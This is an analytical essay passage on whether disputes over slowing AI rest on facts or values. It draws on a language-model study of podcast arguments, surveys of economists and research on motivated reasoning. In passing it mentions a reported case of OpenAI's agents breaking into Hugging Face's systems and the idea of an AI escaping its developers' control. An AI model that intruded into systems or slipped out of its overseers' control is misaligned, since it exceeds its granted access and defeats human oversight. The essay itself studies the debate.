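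Carlsmith thinks Anthropic may one day have to do that. A reader of his essay quoted an interview in which Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, said that if he ran an AI company, he would stop when an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, his decision would depend on whether stopping would lead governments and other companies to act or just make them laugh. To find out, he would ask his policy team and people with contacts at other companies. That is a sensible way for a company to decide, but a private company would still be making the decision, which is what Coxon objected to.

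## Which disagreements are about facts and which about values

Coxon and Marks both think AI is extremely dangerous, so a better forecast would probably not settle whether Coxon was right to leave Anthropic. Most disputes over AI policy are harder to sort into facts and values. An argument for a pause usually contains claims about what is happening, guesses about what will happen, and at least one judgement about what would be good, and two people can disagree about any of these.

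Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, divide the premises of an argument into five kinds. In an argument about a slowdown, they might look like this:

- Current fact, a claim about what is or has been the case: "OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems."
- Forecast, a claim about what will be the case: "AI will automate AI research by 2028."
- Causal claim, about what leads to what: "A six-month pause would let researchers make the next models safer."
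- Definition, about what a word covers: "A peaceful handover of decisions to AI counts as loss of control."
- Evaluation, about what is good or acceptable: "A 1% risk of extinction is too high a price for earlier cures."

People can check a current fact and wait to see whether a forecast comes true. Experiments can test some causal claims. Two people who use a word differently can agree on one meaning or use a separate word for each. None of these methods settles a disagreement about values, although people sometimes change their values when they see what those values imply.

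### Granting each other's forecasts

One way to tell whether two people disagree about facts or values is to ask whether they would still disagree if they made the same forecasts, including forecasts of what a policy would do.

Ana and Boris would agree about the slowdown if they agreed on how likely it is to hold, so their disagreement is about facts. Ana and Clara disagree even though they share every forecast, so their disagreement is about values.

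Whether a disagreement is about facts or values can depend on whose forecasts are used. Suppose Hugo, like Boris, doubts that the slowdown would hold and, like Clara, thinks a catastrophe would be only 30 times as bad as the delay. If Ana accepts Hugo's forecasts, they both oppose the slowdown. If Hugo accepts Ana's, he still opposes it, because his gain of 0.75 is less than his loss of 1.15. Their different values therefore affect the decision only if Ana's forecasts are right.

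The test can also expose disagreements between allies. Boris and Clara both oppose the slowdown, but Boris would support it if he accepted Clara's forecasts. A campaign that relied on both could lose Boris's support once governments had good tools for enforcing a slowdown.

Before running the test, people need to check that they mean the same thing by "catastrophe". If Clara counted anything that kills a million people as a catastrophe, her lower figure for the loss might come from her definition rather than her values.

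### What podcast guests disagree about

Koçak and colleagues applied their five kinds to the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews that often covers AI. They used episodes from April 2018 to March 2026, nearly 500 in all, and had language models do most of the work:

1. The models summarised what each guest said about AI's risks and effects.
2. They extracted each guest's conclusions and the premises behind them, labelled each premise by kind, and filled in premises that the argument needed but the guest had not stated. This produced 1,943 conclusions about AI risk.
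3. They sorted the conclusions by topic and marked each one optimistic, pessimistic or neutral. On existential risk, 87 were optimistic and 106 pessimistic.
4. They compared every optimistic conclusion on existential risk with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, which made 9,182 pairs. In 7,526 of them (82%), they judged that nobody could consistently hold both conclusions.
5. In those pairs they looked for premises that contradicted each other, called divergences, and decided which ones were roots.

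At most stages DeepSeek and Claude did the task separately, and GPT-4.1 compared their answers and made the final decision.

A root disagreement is one that does not depend on any other. Suppose one person expects AI to improve slowly and therefore thinks safety rules can keep up, while another disagrees on both points. If they came to agree about the speed, they would probably agree about the rules too, so the disagreement about speed is the root.

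Two doctoral students checked the extraction. They worked through 30 of the summaries themselves, then reviewed the models' version. In November 2025, at least one of them had reservations about 11 of 109 arguments. In June 2026, they reviewed a newer output from the same summaries, accepted 196 of 200 arguments without reservation, and found nothing invented.

That is a good result for the extraction, but the students started from model-written summaries, and Koçak and colleagues report no similar check of the later steps, which are harder. On existential risk, DeepSeek and Claude both matched the final decision about what was a root only 72.5% of the time.

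The table gives each kind's share of the root divergences. The figures in brackets give each kind's share of all the premises in the same arguments, which is the share of root divergences we would expect if guests were equally likely to disagree about every premise.

| Kind of premise | Existential risk | Jobs | AI companionship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal claim | 40.1% (28.6%) | 37.8% (29.0%) | 42.3% (24.0%) |
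| Forecast | 25.7% (10.7%) | 47.8% (18.9%) | 10.7% (12.1%) |
| Current fact | 19.0% (38.6%) | 7.5% (33.8%) | 6.9% (34.2%) |
| Evaluation | 11.1% (16.6%) | 6.7% (15.8%) | 29.6% (25.6%) |
| Definition | 4.0% (5.5%) | 0.2% (2.5%) | 10.4% (4.1%) |

About two-thirds of the roots of disagreement on existential risk are causal claims or forecasts. Guests talked about current facts more than anything else but disagreed about them only half as often as one would expect.

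An earlier abstract of *Why They Disagree*, on the website of the business school INSEAD, said that neither the debate on existential risk nor the one on jobs "involves significant disagreements on moral values". The September 2026 version says only that evaluations are never the largest source of disagreement.

### LeCun and Yampolskiy

Koçak and colleagues' main example is a comparison of Yann LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety. LeCun concluded that people overstate the catastrophic risks and that developers can manage them through gradual development and countermeasures. Yampolskiy concluded that controlling superintelligence is effectively impossible in the long run, because nobody can guarantee permanent safety. The models found seven divergences, of which three were roots:

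- A forecast: LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, through slightly smarter systems. Yampolskiy expects AI systems to keep improving, modify themselves and come into contact with malicious people.
- A causal claim: LeCun thinks people could use good AI systems to stop rogue ones. Yampolskiy thinks an existential catastrophe leaves no second chance.
- A current fact: LeCun says that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies. Yampolskiy thinks that record is no guide to mistakes from which nobody can recover.

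The models traced the other four divergences to disagreement about the forecast. In one of them, LeCun compares AI to jet engines, which engineers made safer over decades, while Yampolskiy compares permanently safe AI to a perpetual motion machine.

Koçak and colleagues conclude that the two men disagree about three questions that people could research, not about values, since both treat extinction as unacceptable. That seems too quick. The models extracted no evaluations from either man's argument, so there were no stated values to compare.

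LeCun's and Yampolskiy's conclusions may be compatible. LeCun doesn't claim that safety can be guaranteed, and Yampolskiy mostly argues that it can't be. He says a guarantee would require the most complex software ever written to run without bugs for a hundred years or more. Someone could accept that and still call the risk manageable, as most people do with jet engines. Whether "manageable" is good enough depends on how much remaining risk a person will accept, which is a value judgment. The two men probably disagree about the size of the danger, but they may also be holding AI to different standards of safety.

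The main forecasts are compatible too. AI could improve gradually for years and still end up modifying itself.

### Jobs and companionship

Nearly half the roots of disagreement in the debate on jobs are forecasts. The economist Paul Krugman and the investor Kai-Fu Lee, for example, disagree about whether software can already replace many workers and whether it soon will. Statisticians can measure the first, and the second will become clear with time. Koçak and colleagues therefore think this debate is the easiest of the three to resolve.

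Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI or automation to eliminate jobs, but they disagree about facts and values. The factual questions are whether the gains will spread widely and whether displaced workers will find new work without government help. The value questions are whether the change is desirable despite the harm to social stability, and whether something that benefits people on average but hurts many of them calls for emergency action.

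Values play a much larger part in the debate over AI companionship. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the chatbot company Replika, says that 80% of conversations with its chatbot make users feel better immediately. Andrew Huberman, a neuroscientist and podcaster, does not dispute such figures, but he prefers human contact and thinks AI should not replace it. They could agree on every measurement of loneliness and still disagree about whether an artificial friend is a good thing.

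This contrast is less certain than it looks in the table, because the companionship debate has only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions. Evaluations and definitions were more common among the divergences than among the premises, but chance could explain the difference. Only about a quarter of the pairs contradicted each other, so many of these guests were talking about different things.

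### Do values really matter so little?

The results on existential risk don't show that values play a small part in policy disputes. Koçak and colleagues compared optimists about the danger with pessimists, and those two groups disagree mostly about p in the formula. Ana, Boris and Clara all put the risk of catastrophe at 10%, so the models would probably have classified all three as pessimists and never compared them with each other. The method could not have found the difference in values between Ana and Clara.

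Comparing guests' views on regulation would have addressed this question more directly. The podcast's guests drew 157 conclusions about regulation, more than about jobs, but Koçak and colleagues did not compare them in pairs. When Altman and Dalio argued about whether a change called for government action, half the roots of their disagreement were evaluations. But one pair is weak evidence, and Krugman's argument against another policy, a universal basic income, rested entirely on the factual question of whether robots were taking everyone's jobs.

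Guests also tend not to state their values. The models had to infer 42.5% of the evaluations, compared with about 5% of the forecasts. When a model fills a gap in an argument, it is likely to add something that almost everyone accepts. For instance, the models inferred from the historian Yuval Noah Harari's warning about AI and intimacy that destroying the foundations of human society would be very bad, which optimists also believe. The values that divide people over AI policy are more specific, such as how many years of delay they would accept for a one-point cut in the risk, and a podcast guest has little reason to mention them.

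Koçak and colleagues' first reply to the worry about unstated values is that the models' comparison includes inferred values and revealed disagreements about them in the companionship debate. This shows that the method can detect some hidden value conflicts, but not how many it misses.

Their second reply is that the 2023 collaboration between sceptics and concerned participants lasted eight weeks, long enough for unstated values to surface, and still found mainly factual disagreements. But Rosenberg and colleagues also chose their participants for their different risk estimates and asked them about probabilities. Both studies are good evidence about why people disagree over the size of the risk, but neither selected people who agreed about the risk and wanted different policies.

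The 11.1% also depends on how the models identified roots. Evaluations make up about 16% of all divergences on existential risk, almost exactly their share of the premises. Their share falls to 11.1% among roots, after the models classified some of them as dependent on other disagreements. That classification may well be right, since someone who thinks AI is harmless will naturally object to restricting it. But the finding that people disagree about values less than expected holds only for roots.

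### When economists share the facts

Disputes among economists are a closer parallel to the AI policy dispute, because researchers have asked the same economists about facts, values and policies. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that differences over economic policy usually come from different beliefs about what the policies would do. *Economists' Views about Parameters, Values, and Policies* (Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba, 1998) tested this by surveying 65 labour economists and 69 public finance economists at leading American universities. They estimated quantities such as the effect of the minimum wage on teenage employment, rated policies from 0 (strongly oppose) to 100 (strongly favour), and answered questions about values such as redistribution and individual responsibility.

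In two surveys, economists' policy views were usually more closely related to their values than to their estimates. The median labour economist thought that raising the minimum wage by 10% would reduce teenage employment by 1%, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from no effect to a 3% fall. Yet the middle half of their scores for raising the minimum wage ranged from 37 to 76. Of the 13 policies in the surveys, a higher petrol tax was the only one on which at least three-quarters of respondents took the same side.

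The survey may exaggerate the role of values. Fuchs and colleagues had to judge which estimates were relevant to each policy, and estimates they left out might have explained more. A question about redistribution is also close to a question about welfare payments, so the answers were bound to correlate.

More research seems to bring economists closer together. The Chicago Maroon, a student newspaper, described another set of 80 surveys. The economists were unanimous in 32 of them and disagreed least on topics that had been studied a great deal. AI policy has been studied much less than the minimum wage, so more evidence could narrow the dispute considerably, but the economists' example suggests that some people would still want different policies.

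### Forecasts that follow interests

Evidence may not settle even a purely factual dispute if people's forecasts rest on something else. One possibility is motivated reasoning, the tendency to judge evidence by whether one wants its conclusion to be true. A person might want to believe that AI is safe because they own shares in an AI company, or that it is dangerous because their career depends on preventing the danger. They might also come to doubt the problem because they dislike the proposed remedy.

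People can easily adjust their factual beliefs about AI to fit their values, because nobody has measured most of the quantities. Suppose Ana learns that the slowdown she supports would put government inspectors in every data centre, and she hates the idea. Without quite noticing, she lowers the chance that the slowdown would hold from 50% to 40%, the share of the risk it would remove from 50% to 40%, and the risk itself from 10% to 9%. No one could call any one of these changes unreasonable, but together they cut her expected gain from 2.5 percentage points to 1.44. That is just below the 1.5 points she assigns to the slowdown's drawbacks, so she now opposes it. Her dislike of inspectors may be a good reason to oppose the slowdown, but it belongs among the drawbacks. Anyone who sorted the premises of her new argument into facts and values would find that only her factual beliefs had changed.

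The podcast data are consistent with this worry but don't prove it. Koçak and colleagues controlled for topic and found that technical staff from industry had a little under half the odds academics had of reaching a pessimistic rather than neutral conclusion. Working in industry may make people more optimistic, but optimists may also be more likely to join it, and people who build AI may know something that others don't. People's interests don't fully determine their views, since Hubinger and Marks both work at Anthropic and still warn of extinction.

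Group loyalty could have a similar effect. In the early 1980s the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Risk and Culture* that communities choose which dangers to fear partly to defend their way of life. Someone who distrusts big business will readily believe that its products are dangerous, while someone who distrusts government will suspect that officials are exaggerating. Dan Kahan and colleagues reported in 2012 that Americans who knew more science and were better with numbers were more divided along cultural lines over climate change. If the same is true of AI, teaching the public more about it could drive people further apart.

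There is also evidence that people can be persuaded of things that don't suit them. Conspiracy theorists' belief fell substantially, and stayed lower, after they talked to an AI system that answered their particular reasons with evidence. Researchers had long assumed that they were nearly impossible to persuade, because the theories met some psychological need. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that these conversations work even when people think they are talking to a human. Answering someone's specific objection about AI risk might therefore succeed where a general lecture would fail.

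People can also disagree for a long time without being biased. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that rational people cannot disagree if they start from the same assumptions, know one another's estimates, and know that everyone is rational. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that the first condition is especially doubtful in practice. The sceptics and the concerned participants of 2023 started from different assumptions about how the world works. Those assumptions are about facts rather than values, but no measurement of today's AI will show which set is right.

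Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that their five kinds have no separate place for such disagreements, or for disagreements about what counts as evidence. For example, the investor Marc Andreessen dismisses arguments about existential risk as untestable, while Eliezer Yudkowsky describes how an AI might escape its developers' control. The models recorded this as a dispute about a current fact, but the two men mainly disagree about whether such a description counts as evidence before an escape has happened.

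### Whose change of mind counts

In the 2023 project, each side expected to learn most from a change of mind among experts it already trusted. The table gives the value of such news as a share of the value of knowing for certain whether AI would cause a catastrophe:

| News by 2030 | Value to the median sceptic | Value to the median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Whether superforecasters become much more worried | 1.15% | 0.43% |
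| Whether leading alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 0% | 2.43% |

The groups also differed over how much a theoretical solution to alignment would change their estimates. If a panel chosen by the concerned side judged that researchers had found one, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate to 2%, while the median sceptic would not change theirs.

People may follow their own side's experts because they expect experts they trust to change their minds only for a good reason. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is more likely than loyalty to friends they want to agree with. That seems right for most participants, and deferring to experts is sensible on a subject nobody can master alone. But it also means that new evidence may have little effect on either side until that side's own experts accept it.

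### Signs that a dispute has become one of identity

Koçak and colleagues warn that disagreements about forecasts and causes "may harden into conflicts of identity and value", which would make them much harder to resolve. One warning sign would be a gap between political parties. In 2020, 85% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans said that protecting the environment should be a top priority for the president and Congress. Rosenberg and colleagues asked how likely a similar split over AI was by 2030, with one party's share at least double the other's. The median answer was 20% in both groups.

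The parties could agree about the danger and still disagree about what government should do, so such a split would not be proof. It would be more worrying if Democrats and Republicans gave different answers to simple factual questions, such as whether OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

Another sign would be that unrelated beliefs go together. Whether AI will seek power has almost nothing to do with whether inspectors can find a hidden data centre, or with how many lives faster medical progress would save. If nearly everyone who feared AI also thought that treaties were easy to enforce and that delay would do little harm, and nearly everyone else thought the opposite, people would probably be following their group. The debate among specialists has not reached that point. Amodei and wolajacy, for instance, both take the danger seriously and still oppose a pause.

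The clearest sign that identity is driving a disagreement would be people ignoring evidence they had said would persuade them. In 2023, for example, the median sceptic expected to raise their risk estimate tenfold if METR found certain dangerous abilities in AI. If METR reports this and the sceptics don't raise their estimates, they may have since learned something else that reassures them. If they can't say what it was, identity becomes a more likely explanation.

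Researchers could look for this before 2030. In two studies of political ideology with 6,181 participants in total, *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes, 2025) treated rigidity as a failure to update beliefs on evidence. A similar study could give people on both sides of the AI debate the same new safety result, tell half of them it came from Anthropic and half that it came from a campaign for a pause, and compare how far their estimates moved. Some difference would be reasonable, since people have grounds to trust one source more than the other. But if the stated source made a large difference even after participants had checked the result themselves, they would be responding more to the group behind it than to the evidence.
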